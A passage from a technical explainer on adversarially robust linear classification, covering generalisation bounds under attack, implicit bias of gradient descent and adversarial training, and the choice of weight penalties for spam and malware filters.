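Although the size of the weights does not affect robust error, it does affect how much the training loss reveals about it. If an attack of radius ε can cause an error on an example, the example's margin is at most ε‖w‖∗. Provided that ε‖w‖∗ is below 1, its hinge loss is then at least 1 - ε‖w‖∗. If a share r of the training examples is vulnerable in this way, the mean hinge loss must be at least r(1 - ε‖w‖∗). Rearranging gives

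robust error on the training data ≤ mean hinge loss / (1 - ε‖w‖∗).

For example, if ‖w‖∗ = 2, ε = 0.1 and the mean hinge loss is 0.08, the robust error is at most 0.08/0.8, or 10%. The same argument works for logistic loss, which is at least ln(1 + exp(-ε‖w‖∗)) on any vulnerable example. That lower bound is about 0.598 here, so a mean logistic loss of 0.08 would guarantee a robust error of at most 13.4%. Unlike the hinge bound, the logistic bound doesn't require ε‖w‖∗ to be below 1.

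Dividing w and b by 1 - ε‖w‖∗ leaves the predictions unchanged and gives a classifier whose mean hinge loss under the worst attack equals the right-hand side of the hinge bound. Training on the attacked hinge loss therefore finds the classifier for which this bound is lowest.

The bound also shows what a penalty contributes. It is at most r exactly when

mean hinge loss + rε‖w‖∗ ≤ r.

If r is the lowest bound that any classifier can achieve, the data miner finds the classifier that achieves it by minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus a dual-norm penalty of strength rε. With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the strength is 0.01 for an averaged loss, or 50 for a loss summed over 5,000 examples. By the equivalence theorem, a strength of 50 corresponds to a shared budget large enough to move 500 examples by 0.1 each. The right penalty can be much weaker than ε even when the adversary can move every input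 by ε, because only a minority of examples are near enough to the boundary to matter.

### From training data to new data

A low robust error on the training data is of little use if the classifier has merely fitted their peculiarities. The usual way to bound this risk is to measure how well a class of classifiers could fit pure noise. Replace the labels with random signs σ₁, ..., σₙ, each equally likely to be +1 or -1, and find the classifier in the class whose scores agree with them best. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the average, over all random signs, of the largest value of

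(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the score of example i. A class that can match any pattern of signs has a high complexity, and its training error says little about its error on new data.

To apply this under attack, take a ramp loss that falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin 1. It is never below the 0-1 loss and never above the hinge loss. With probability at least 1 - δ, every classifier in the class then satisfies

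robust error on new data ≤ mean attacked hinge loss + 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the attacked margins, yᵢ w·xᵢ - ε‖w‖∗ (without an intercept). The last term is about 0.04 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out how much an l-infinity attack adds to R for linear classifiers. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to attacks measured in any lᵣ norm, where the lᵣ norm is the r-th root of the sum of the r-th powers of the absolute values. If the lₚ norm of the weights is at most W and there are d features, then

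R ≤ ordinary complexity + (εW / (2√n)) × max(d^(1 - 1/r - 1/p), 1).

They also proved that R is at least as large as the ordinary complexity, and at least as large as the extra term divided by √2. R must therefore depend on d whenever the exponent is positive.

The extra term comes from -ε‖w‖∗, the part of the attacked margin that is the same for every example. Adding it up over n examples with random signs gives -ε‖w‖∗ times the sum of the signs, which is typically about √n in size. The worst case is the classifier in the class with the largest dual norm. For an l-infinity attack, the dual norm is the l1 norm. Among weights with an l2 norm of W, the l1 norm is largest when all the weights have equal magnitude, where it reaches W√d. If the data miner instead limits the l1 norm itself to W, the factor of √d disappears.

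The following table gives the extra term for l-infinity attacks with n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and W = 1.

| Features | Limit on the l2 norm | Limit on the l1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.007 | 0.0005 |
| 784 | 0.014 | 0.0005 |
| 3,136 | 0.028 | 0.0005 |

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the data miner should penalise an lₚ norm with p between 1 and the order of the dual norm. Against l-infinity attacks, only the l1 norm qualifies, while against l2 attacks, either the l1 or the l2 norm works. If the attack's l1 norm is limited, as when an adversary can make only a few large changes, every choice of p avoids the dependence on d. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) identifies this bound as the source of the advice to penalise the dual norm during training.

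However, the comparison in the table favours the l1 norm, because it sets W = 1 in both columns. Suppose the only good classifier for 784 features gives them all equal weight. If its l2 norm is 1, its l1 norm is 28, so the data miner would need W = 28 to include it. The extra term would then be 28 × 0.0005 = 0.014, the same as under the l2 limit. An l1 limit improves the guarantee only if some classifier with a small l1 norm also fits the data well, and such a classifier usually relies on few features.

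These bounds depend on the size of the weights, but they are consistent with the scaling argument because the attacked hinge loss in the bound is positive for any margin below 1, which fixes the scale. A data miner who halved the weights to reduce R would also halve the margins, which would raise the loss on examples that used to have a margin just above 1. The size of the weights matters relative to the margins they achieve, and this ratio is the inverse of the distance to the boundary.

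### Does an l1 penalty narrow the gap in practice?

Yin and colleagues tested their theory on the MNIST digits. They trained linear classifiers for all ten classes, using logistic loss under attack and an l1 penalty. They used only 1,000 training images at a time, to make the gap between training and test error easy to see, and repeated each setting ten times. The gap between training and test error under attack shrank as the penalty grew stronger.

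This supports the bound but does not show that the penalty reduced robust error. An extreme penalty would set every weight to zero, and the gap would vanish because the classifier would do equally badly on the training and test images. The data miner wants the sum of the training error and the gap to be low, and the penalty raises the training error while lowering the gap.

In a second experiment, they dropped the penalty and varied the number of pixels. They shrank the images from 784 pixels to 196 and enlarged them to 3,136 by replacing each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2, which keeps the image's l2 norm the same. The gap grew with the number of pixels.

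Enlarging the image also makes the attack stronger relative to it. If the four copies of a pixel each have weight v, they contribute 4v × a/2 = 2va to the score, and an attack of radius ε can change that by 4vε. The original pixel with weight 2v would contribute the same 2va, but the attack could change it by only 2vε. Attacking the enlarged image with radius ε is therefore equivalent to attacking the original with radius 2ε. This doubling from four times as many pixels is the √d factor in the bound, and it reflects the use of l-infinity attacks as much as the difficulty of learning in high dimensions.

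### How many examples does robustness need?

The bounds above are upper limits, so a data miner may do better on particular data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which no method can do much better. Each class follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every feature. The class means are θ and -θ, where θ has length √d.

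To see the difficulty, suppose that each of 10,000 features has mean 1 in the positive class and -1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier using one feature is wrong 42% of the time, but one using all the features can separate the classes almost perfectly. The data miner can even learn the weight vector from a single example, by multiplying the example by its label. On new inputs, the margin then averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the error rate is far below 1%.

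An l-infinity attack of radius 0.25 lowers every margin by 0.25 times the l1 norm of the weights. With weights from a single example, the attack lowers the margins by about 10,200 and succeeds on about half of all inputs. If the data miner averages four examples, the attack lowers the margins by only about 5,400, their standard deviation falls to about 1,350, and the robust error is below 0.1%. Noise in the weights does more harm under attack because the adversary chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up across features, whereas on an ordinary input they partly cancel.

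In general, if σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), one example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%, and a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of 1%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every method needs at least this many for robust error, up to a factor of log d. With fewer examples, the expected robust error is close to 1/2, no better than labelling every input the same. Doubling the radius ε or multiplying the number of features d by sixteen quadruples the number of examples required.

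This lower limit applies to every loss and penalty. It is consistent with the bound for l1 penalties because θ has many nonzero entries in this model, so no classifier with a small l1 norm fits well.

A second model in the same paper has features that are always 1 or -1, each slightly more likely to match the label than not. One example is again enough for a low ordinary error, but the number linear classifiers need to resist attack grows roughly as ε²d/log d. Rounding each altered feature to the nearer of 1 and -1 before applying the linear classifier removes the need for more data, because it undoes any change too small to flip a feature's sign. Rounding would not stop a spammer who adds a whole word to a message, since that changes the feature from one permitted value to the other.

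### The trade-off with ordinary accuracy

For normally distributed inputs, researchers can calculate the robust error of a trained classifier almost exactly instead of bounding it. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, let the number of examples n and the number of features d grow together with a fixed ratio n/d. An unknown vector of true weights determines the labels, possibly with noise. The data miner minimises a convex loss under attack plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². In this limit, the errors depend on only a few quantities, which researchers can find by solving a small system of equations. Simulations with 1,000 features already agree closely with the theory.

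The analysis splits robust error into ordinary error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the adversary can turn into errors. When labels have no noise, ordinary error is the angle between the data miner's weights and the true weights, after rescaling the features to equal variance, divided by 180 degrees. Boundary error depends on this angle and on the largest change in score that the attack can cause, measured in standard deviations of the score. The larger that change, the higher the boundary error.

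Suppose the true score is 0.95 times a robust part plus 0.31 times a fragile part, where the two parts are independent normal variables with standard deviation 1. An adversary can shift the robust part by up to 0.1 if it attacks only that part, or the fragile part by up to 1 if it attacks only that one. If it attacks both, it can shift each by a fraction of its limit, and the squares of the two fractions can add up to at most 1. The formulas of Tanner and colleagues then give the following errors.

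| Classifier | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Halfway in angle | 5.1% | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| Robust part only | 10.1% | 4.5% | 14.6% |

Ignoring the fragile part lowers ordinary accuracy by 10 percentage points but reduces robust error by 11. If attacks occurred only half the time, the expected error would be 12.8% with the true weights and about 12.3% with only the robust part. The halfway classifier would do better than either, at about 10.3%. The best choice therefore depends on how often attacks happen.

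This trade-off arises only when features differ in how easily the adversary can disturb them. With a single type of feature and an attack limited in the l2 norm, the attack shifts the score by the same number of standard deviations whatever the direction of the weights, so the true weights have the lowest ordinary and robust error. Tanner and colleagues proved that, in this case, the difference in either error between training against an attack and ordinary training shrinks in proportion to d/n, so it almost disappears once data are plentiful.

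When there are two types of feature, the choice of which to defend matters however much data there is. Shifting the defence towards the fragile features raises ordinary error and lowers boundary error, and the total falls if the attack is weak enough. If the attack acts mainly on features unrelated to the label, the data miner can remove the boundary error entirely, without losing accuracy, by training against a strong enough attack. If it acts on features that matter for the label, there is one best training radius, which the data miner has to find by testing.

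The data miner cannot reproduce these effects by adjusting λ. Tanner and colleagues tuned λ for the lowest ordinary error at each training radius, and the result still depended on the radius. They found that, for small radii, training under attack is approximately ordinary training with two added penalties, a norm of w and the square of that norm. Both penalties use the norm that matches the attack, so they can weigh some features more heavily than others, unlike the standard squared l2 penalty.

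### When should the penalty match the attack?

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, used the same approach to compare penalties. The inputs are independent normal features with equal variance, and the labels have no noise. The data miner minimises the logistic loss under attack plus λ times the sum of |wⱼ|ʳ over the features, where r = 1 gives the l1 penalty and r = 2 gives the squared l2 penalty. They chose the best λ for each penalty, so the results compare the penalties at their most effective strengths. In practice, a data miner would have to estimate that strength from held-out data under a simulated attack.

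Against l-infinity attacks, the l1 penalty had a lower robust error than the l2 penalty only when data were scarce and the attack was strong. With as many examples as features, the best penalty order was 2 when there was no attack, and it moved smoothly towards 1 as the attack radius grew. At moderate radii, an order between 1 and 2 was better than either. The data alone did not give l1 an advantage, since l2 was best without an attack.

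The same pattern held for other attacks. With one example for every ten features, the best order moved towards 2 as l₂ attacks grew stronger, and towards 3 for attacks in the l₃/₂ norm, whose dual is the l₃ norm. Fixing λ at 0.0001 instead of tuning it did not change the pattern. A data miner who expects weak attacks therefore gains little from matching the dual norm exactly, and may lose accuracy by doing so.

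The advantage of the l1 penalty comes from boundary error. If a classifier gives equal weight to k features, each with standard deviation 1, an l-infinity attack of radius ε can shift its score by ε√k standard deviations. In the high-dimensional analysis, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because otherwise the attack would defeat every classifier that uses most of the features. With 1,000 features and a radius of 0.2/√1,000, the attack shifts the score by 0.2 standard deviations if the classifier uses all the features, but by only 0.02 if it uses ten. An l1 penalty tends to set many weights to zero, so it favours classifiers that use few features.

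As the ratio of examples to features approaches zero, the boundary error disappears under the l1 penalty but not under the others that Vilucchio and colleagues tried. However, ordinary error approaches 50% at the same time, so the robust error approaches that of a classifier that gives every input the same label. The l1 penalty is most useful between this extreme and the point where data are so plentiful that the choice of penalty matters little.

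Vilucchio and colleagues studied attacks that can change some features more easily than others. They divided 1,000 features into two equal blocks and made squared changes to the second block count 2.5 times as much towards the adversary's limit. The matching penalty counts squared weights on the first block 2.5 times as much, because the adversary can change that block more easily. It gave a lower robust error than either the ordinary l2 penalty or one with the factors reversed, and the gap widened as attacks got stronger. This may be because the part of their Rademacher bound that grows with ε depends on the largest dual norm the penalty permits, so a mismatch does more harm under stronger attacks.

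The exact results describe averages over idealised data, while the Rademacher bounds hold for any distribution but may be loose. Both suggest penalising the dual norm when attacks are strong and data are limited. Real features are seldom independent or normally distributed, though Vilucchio and colleagues cite work suggesting that many high-dimensional problems behave as if they were. Neither kind of result identifies the norm that describes a real adversary, which the data miner needs to know to choose the matching penalty.

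### Attacks that do not change the true score

Robust error may also exaggerate the problem, because it includes attacks that change the input's true class. If the adversary moves an input across the true boundary as well as the data miner's, the classifier's changed prediction may be correct. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these cases by calling an attack consistent if it leaves the score under the true weights unchanged.

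A consistent attack can exploit only the part of w perpendicular to the true weights. For l2 attacks on features with equal variance, this reduces the effective radius by a factor equal to the sine of the angle between the two weight vectors. Suppose the cosine of the angle is 0.95, which gives an ordinary error of 10.1%. If an unrestricted attack can shift the score by 0.5 standard deviations, the robust error is 38.9%. A consistent attack of the same size can shift the score by only 0.16 standard deviations, which gives an error of 17.5%.

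The data miner can reduce this error by learning weights closer to the true ones or by making the perpendicular part smaller in the dual norm. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that the dual norm of w is an upper limit on this size, which is another reason to penalise that norm. The scaling argument still applies, so the penalty helps only if it shrinks the perpendicular part relative to the whole score. More data help with both, and in their calculations the error under consistent attacks fell faster than robust error as the number of examples per feature grew. If the true weights can take a continuous range of values, even the best method learns them imperfectly at any finite ratio of examples to features, so some vulnerability remains.

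Requiring attacks to preserve the exact true score is stricter than requiring them to preserve the true label, because a spammer can make a message somewhat less spam-like and it will still be spam. In the example, the error under attacks that preserve the label therefore lies between 17.5% and 38.9%.

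## What happens without a regularisation term?

Since the size of the weights has no direct effect on robust error, a data miner might consider setting λ to zero. The result depends on whether the training data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie observe in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that with very many features, almost any finite data set is separable. If a spam filter has more word features than training messages, its training data are usually separable.

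### Weights that grow for ever

A linear classifier with no intercept is trained on two examples, a positive one at (2, 2) and a negative one at (-2, -1). Apart from the scale and the sign of one example, this is a data set that Feng and Paudice (2026) use in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. The weights (0.4, 0.2) give margins of 1.2 and 1 and a total logistic loss of 0.58. Multiplying the weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the loss to about 0.00005.

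No finite weights minimise the logistic loss on separable data. If u separates the data, the slope of the total loss in the direction of u is

-Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ(u·xᵢ),

where aᵢ is again the size of the loss's slope at example i. Under logistic loss every aᵢ is positive, and so is every yᵢ(u·xᵢ), so the loss falls in this direction from any starting point. It approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

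A data miner with this payoff has no best reply to separable data, because doubling any separating weights improves the payoff. A Nash equilibrium can therefore exist only if the adversary's changes make the data non-separable. Restricting the weights to a closed and bounded set, as Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer do, would ensure that a best reply exists.

With hinge loss, by contrast, the data miner has infinitely many best replies, because any weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 bring the loss to zero. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both best replies, but an l-infinity attack needs a radius of 2 to reach the first boundary and only 1 to reach the second. Hinge loss alone gives the data miner no reason to prefer (1, 0), the safer choice.

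### As the penalty goes to zero

Even a very weak penalty is enough to determine the direction of w. Rosset and colleagues add λ times the sum of |wⱼ|ᵖ to the loss and let λ shrink towards zero. On separable data, under both hinge and logistic loss, the direction of w approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin for a given lₚ norm. With p = 2, this is the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example in Euclidean distance.

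The two losses lead there in different ways. Under hinge loss, a weak enough penalty leaves every margin at 1 or more, and the data miner then picks the shortest weight vector that achieves this. In the example this vector is (0.4, 0.2), and with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² it is the exact solution for every positive λ up to 5. Under logistic loss, the weight vector lengthens as λ falls, and the data point with the smallest margin comes to dominate the total loss. At length 10, a weight vector in the direction (2, 1) gives about a twentieth of the loss of one in the direction (1, 0), although its smallest margin is only 12% larger.

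Logistic regression approaches the limit slowly as λ shrinks. The ratio of the second weight to the first is about 0.59 at λ = 0.001 and 0.53 at λ = 0.000001, compared with 0.5 in the limit. The theorem also requires the loss to fall to zero quickly enough as the margin grows, which rules out a loss such as 1/margin.

The choice of norm still matters as the weight on the penalty goes to zero. With an l1 penalty, the direction tends to (1, 0), which is the better one against l-infinity attacks.

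### Gradient descent with no penalty

Gradient descent reaches the same l2 maximum-margin direction without any penalty. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for logistic loss, any separable data set and any starting point, provided that the step size is constant and small enough. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

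where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Researchers call such a preference implicit bias, because it comes from the training method and appears nowhere in the objective.

The reason is similar to the one for a vanishing penalty. Each step adds a combination of the vectors yᵢxᵢ to the weights, with coefficients proportional to aᵢ. Once the margins are large, aᵢ is close to exp(-margin), so the examples nearest the boundary contribute almost all of each update. The weights eventually become a combination of these support vectors, as in the SVM's solution.

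The direction converges very slowly. For almost every data set, its error after t steps shrinks like 1/ln t, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the error in direction.

The loss on new data can rise even while predictions improve, because longer weights increase the loss on every example that the classifier still gets wrong. Soudry and colleagues saw this when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend monitoring the number of errors instead of the loss. If the same happened in adversarial classification, a data miner who judged the classifier by its logistic loss on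 new messages would stop training too early.

The result depends on several details of the training:

- **The intercept.** If the data miner treats the intercept as the weight of a feature that always equals 1, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b² for the given margins, whereas the SVM leaves b out.
- **The loss.** Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the result holds for many losses that vanish faster than any power of the margin, but fails for losses with heavier tails.
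- **The optimiser.** Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, favours small l-infinity norms of w when it uses all the examples at every step. Baek, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that when it uses one example at a time, it can favour small l2 norms on some data sets.

In the two-feature example, favouring a small l-infinity norm gives the direction (1, 1). This direction is the best choice against l1 attacks, but an l-infinity attack with a radius of only 1.5 can defeat it. A data miner who changes the optimiser or the batch size to save time may therefore also change which attacks the filter can withstand.

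### Training on attacked data

Now let the adversary move every input by up to ε. If some classifier keeps every example further than ε from its boundary, the data remain separable after any permitted attack. The attacked logistic loss then has no minimiser either, and gradient descent again picks a direction. Among weights with an l2 norm of 1, it is the direction that maximises

minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) - ε‖w‖∗,

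where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm. This largest value is the robust maximum margin.

For l2 attacks, the dual norm is also the l2 norm, so the second term is ε for every candidate and subtracting it doesn't change the best direction. For l-infinity attacks, the second term is ε‖w‖₁, which is smaller when the weights are concentrated on few features, so the best direction can change.

In the example, the negative point at (-2, -1) gives the smaller margin, 2w₁ + w₂, when both weights are positive. An l-infinity attack lowers this to (2 - ε)w₁ + (1 - ε)w₂. For ε up to 1, the best direction is (2 - ε, 1 - ε). At ε = 1 the adversary can cancel the negative point's second feature, and the best weight on that feature is zero for ε ≥ 1.

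| Training | Direction of w | Distance to nearest example, l2 | Distance to nearest example, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no attack or l2 attack | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent, l-infinity attack of radius 0.5 | (3, 1) | 2.21 | 1.75 |
| Gradient descent, l-infinity attack of radius 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

All three classifiers withstand an l-infinity attack of radius 1 on the training data. Their robust training errors differ only for radii between 1.67 and 2. At 1.8, for instance, the adversary can make the classifier with direction (2, 1) misclassify the negative example, but not the classifier with direction (1, 0). At smaller radii, the benefit of attacked training is the extra distance it leaves for new inputs.

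Li, Fang and colleagues (2020) established the general result in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. They used the exponential loss and expected the analysis to extend to logistic loss. They also showed that the robust maximum-margin classifier minimises a mixture of the l2 norm and the dual norm of w, subject to every unattacked margin being at least 1. The radius ε determines the mixture. Training on attacked data therefore introduces the norm that matches the attack, even though the data miner adds no penalty.

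If ε exceeds the largest achievable distance, no classifier can withstand every attack. Li and colleagues proved that the attacked loss then has a finite minimiser, which also minimises the ordinary loss plus a dual-norm penalty of some strength. In the example, logistic loss under an l-infinity attack of radius above 2 is lowest at w = 0, so the data miner does best by ignoring both features.

### How quickly attacked training works

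For l2 attacks, the final direction is the same with or without an attack, but attacked training can reach it sooner. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) studies logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1. Let γ be the largest achievable distance from the boundary to the nearest example. If ε is below γ, the attacked loss falls like (ln t)²/t, and the number of steps needed to keep every training example at least ε from the boundary grows only polynomially in 1/(γ - ε).

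Ordinary gradient descent can take much longer. The paper's illustration has one positive example at (1, 0) and starts with weights (0, c). The steps never change the second weight, and the first grows no faster than ln(t + 1). With c = 5, reaching a distance of 0.9 takes about 30,000 steps. The theorem gives a much larger number, exp(c/(1 - ε)), but the last inequality in its proof is wrong, and the argument supports only exp(εc/√(1 - ε²)), which is still exponential. Under attack, each step also shortens the current weights, which removes the useless second weight.

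The gradient steps are needed for the faster result. Charles and colleagues also considered a data miner who can pick any classifier in each round, as long as it separates the original data and all previous attacks. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach a given distance grows exponentially with the number of features. A space with many features contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the data miner can keep switching to a new one that defeats all the old attacks but barely separates the data.

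In experiments on artificial data and measurements of two iris species, training under attack quickly reached the distance ε and then slowed down. It also lowered the ordinary training loss faster than ordinary training did. The experiments tracked loss and distance on the training data, so they are evidence about training speed, not about errors on new inputs.

Li and colleagues proved an even larger gain in speed for l2 attacks. If the data miner plans T steps, one minus the cosine of the angle between w and the maximum-margin direction can shrink like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. When ε is close to γ, the attack cancels most of the margin, so w needs a much larger norm to reduce the loss. The part of w that points in other directions stays bounded, so it becomes smaller relative to the whole. But the gap between ε and γ has to shrink roughly like 1/√T, so the data miner must know γ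 almost exactly and fix T in advance. For other attacks with a fixed radius, the guaranteed rate is only logarithmic.

### Larger steps

These results assume a small step size, which for l-infinity attacks may have to be exponentially small in the square root of the number of features. Feng and Paudice proved that, for l-infinity attacks and logistic loss, gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the robust maximum-margin direction. After t steps, the error is at most a constant times (ln ln t)/(ln t).

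The two-feature example attains this rate at ε = 1. With the sign of the negative example flipped, the attacked examples then act like points at (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first weight grows like ln t. The point at (1, 1) keeps raising the second weight, but only like ln ln t, so its ratio to the first tends to zero slowly. After a million steps, the second weight is still roughly a fifth of the first.

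Large steps speed up ordinary training considerably. Feng and Paudice cite a 2024 result that a step size proportional to the planned number of steps T brings the loss down to about 1/T², after an initial period in which it can rise and fall. Two papers from 2026 go further:

- Kale, Marion and Manupriya (2026), in *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, increase the step size on a fixed schedule. The loss falls exponentially without the unstable period.
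- *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) uses a constant step size of 1/δ to reach a loss of δ. The number of steps grows only like a power of ln(1/δ), and the power depends on the margin and the rank of the data.

Both results concern the loss on unattacked data. A longer weight vector lowers that loss without moving the boundary, so the loss can fall faster without the weights approaching a safe direction any faster.

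Under l-infinity attacks, no step size guarantees such fast progress on every data set. For any radius below 2 and any large enough number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct separable data on which the attacked loss is still above a constant after T steps, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often. Their data set is a single example with one feature equal to 2 and 16T⁴ tiny features that the adversary can reverse. The weights on the tiny features keep changing sign, much as the non-robust features did in the game of Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues.

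The construction is extreme, since a budget of 100 steps requires 1.6 billion features. On any fixed data set that remains separable under attack, the attacked loss still falls like 1/t up to logarithmic factors. The result therefore rules out a universal guarantee but gives little reason to expect such failures in an ordinary spam filter.

### What an explicit penalty adds

A squared l2 penalty of any strength λ > 0 gives the data miner exactly one best reply to any altered data set (leaving out the intercept), and every optimiser that converges finds it. Training is also faster in theory. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) show in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* that taking large steps reduces the number of steps needed from about κ to about √κ, up to logarithmic factors. κ is the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to its smallest. For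 κ = 10,000, this is about 100 steps instead of 10,000. Weakening the penalty generally raises κ, so training slows down as λ approaches zero.

A penalty also has an effect when the data are not separable, and a single mislabelled message can be enough to make them non-separable. The three-point example from the earlier sections is not separable. Its unpenalised logistic loss has a finite minimum at about w = 0.69 and b = 1.02, and gradient descent with small steps converges to it. There is no maximum-margin direction for gradient descent to approach, so the training method no longer substitutes for the penalty.

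Even on separable data, the maximum-margin direction may not be the best for new inputs. Rosset and colleagues note that statistical intuition and some experiments support keeping a nonzero penalty, though margin maximisation often predicts reasonably well too. The maximum-margin direction depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, so one unusual message can move it a long way. With a stronger penalty, the data miner can accept a small margin on that message to fit the rest better.

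Finally, a penalty lets the data miner choose which norm of the weights to keep small. Without one, that norm depends on the optimiser and the attacks used in training.

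## Which penalties have protected spam and malware filters?

A data miner who adds a penalty must choose which norm of the weights to keep small. In theory, it should be the dual of the norm that limits the attack, but the theory does not cover how real adversaries alter their messages or programs. Between 2006 and 2018, several research groups trained linear filters with different penalties and simulated attempts to evade them. Most of the simulated adversaries could change only a limited number of features in each spam message or malicious file, and filters that spread their weight over many features were usually harder to evade.

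### Few weights or many

If ten words are equally good signs of spam, one filter might give two of them a weight of 0.5 each, and another might give all ten a weight of 0.1. Each filter adds the weights of the words present in a message, subtracts 0.5, and flags the message if the result is zero or more. A spam message containing all ten words scores 0.5 under either filter. Removing the two words that the first filter uses lowers its score to -0.5, and the message passes. To get past the second filter, the spammer has to remove six words.

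The next table gives three common penalties for these filters.

| Penalty | Two weights of 0.5 | Ten weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| l1 norm | 1 | 1 |
| Half the squared l2 norm | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| l-infinity norm | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The l1 penalty is the same for both, so it does not discourage the fragile filter. In real data some words are slightly better signs than others, and an l1 penalty then tends to concentrate the weight on those. An l-infinity penalty depends only on the largest weight, so once one word has a weight of 0.1, the data miner can give every other word a weight of up to 0.1 without increasing the penalty.

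Sparse weights do better when the adversary can make many small changes and only a few features carry a strong signal. For instance, a filter might use ten numerical features that can take any value. Spam has the value 1 on two of them and 0.2 on the other eight, legitimate mail has −1 and −0.2 on the same features, and the boundary is at a score of zero.

| Filter | Original score of spam | Every feature lowered by 0.4 | Two strong features lowered by 1.25 |
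|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights of 0.5, on the strong features | 1 | 0.6 | -0.25 |
| Ten weights of 0.1 | 0.36 | -0.04 | 0.11 |

The small changes reverse the eight weak features, which then count as evidence that the message is legitimate. The sparse filter ignores those features and still detects the spam. If all ten features were equally informative, the small changes would lower both filters' scores by the same amount, and sparse weights would have no advantage. Since spammers change whole words, this kind of attack suits images and numerical measurements better than word lists.

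### Training against deleted words

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, put the removal of features directly into the data miner's loss. Their adversary can set up to K features of each input to zero. Feature j contributes yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ to the margin of example i, so the worst attack deletes the K features with the largest contributions. The data miner minimises

(1/2)‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 - mᵢ + sᵢ),

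where mᵢ is the original margin, sᵢ is the sum of the K largest contributions, and C sets the weight of the loss relative to the penalty. If K = 2 and a filter uses only two words, the adversary can give every message the same score. The hinge loss for one spam and one legitimate message then averages at least 1, whatever the weights.

Unlike a penalty, sᵢ depends on the words in each message, because deleting an absent word changes nothing. Globerson and Roweis regard penalties that only spread the weight as too generic for a particular task. Their own optimisation problem remains convex, but the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features. They considered it practical for about a thousand examples and a thousand features.

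They also examined a weaker adversary, who has to delete the same K features from every input. That problem is convex too, but they found no efficient way to solve it when K is large. With 57 words and K = 10, there are about 43 billion sets of words to check.

They compared their method with an ordinary SVM on two email collections, one of 4,601 messages with 57 features and the other of 5,000 messages with 185 features. They trained on only 50 messages at a time, tested on 300, and deleted up to 50 features from the test messages. On the first collection, their method made fewer errors than the SVM even when they deleted nothing. They suggest this may be because the spam was changing or because the SVM overfitted the small training set. On the second, their method did better than the SVM with up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, neither method did better than labelling every message legitimate,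 which is wrong about 40% of the time.

The researchers chose the features at random, so these deletions resembled faults more than attacks. They also tuned K on held-out messages with the same number of features deleted, a number that an email provider would not know. The feature-deletion SVM also outperformed an ordinary SVM on spam in the harder tests by Rota Bulò and colleagues, but it did worse than the Nash SVM on real spam from a later period.

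### Measuring how evenly a filter spreads its weight

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, were among those who proposed more even weights as a defence for spam filters. Other researchers averaged several linear classifiers for the same purpose. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes two measures of security that came out of this work, hardness of evasion and weight evenness.

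Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, define evenness as

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞),

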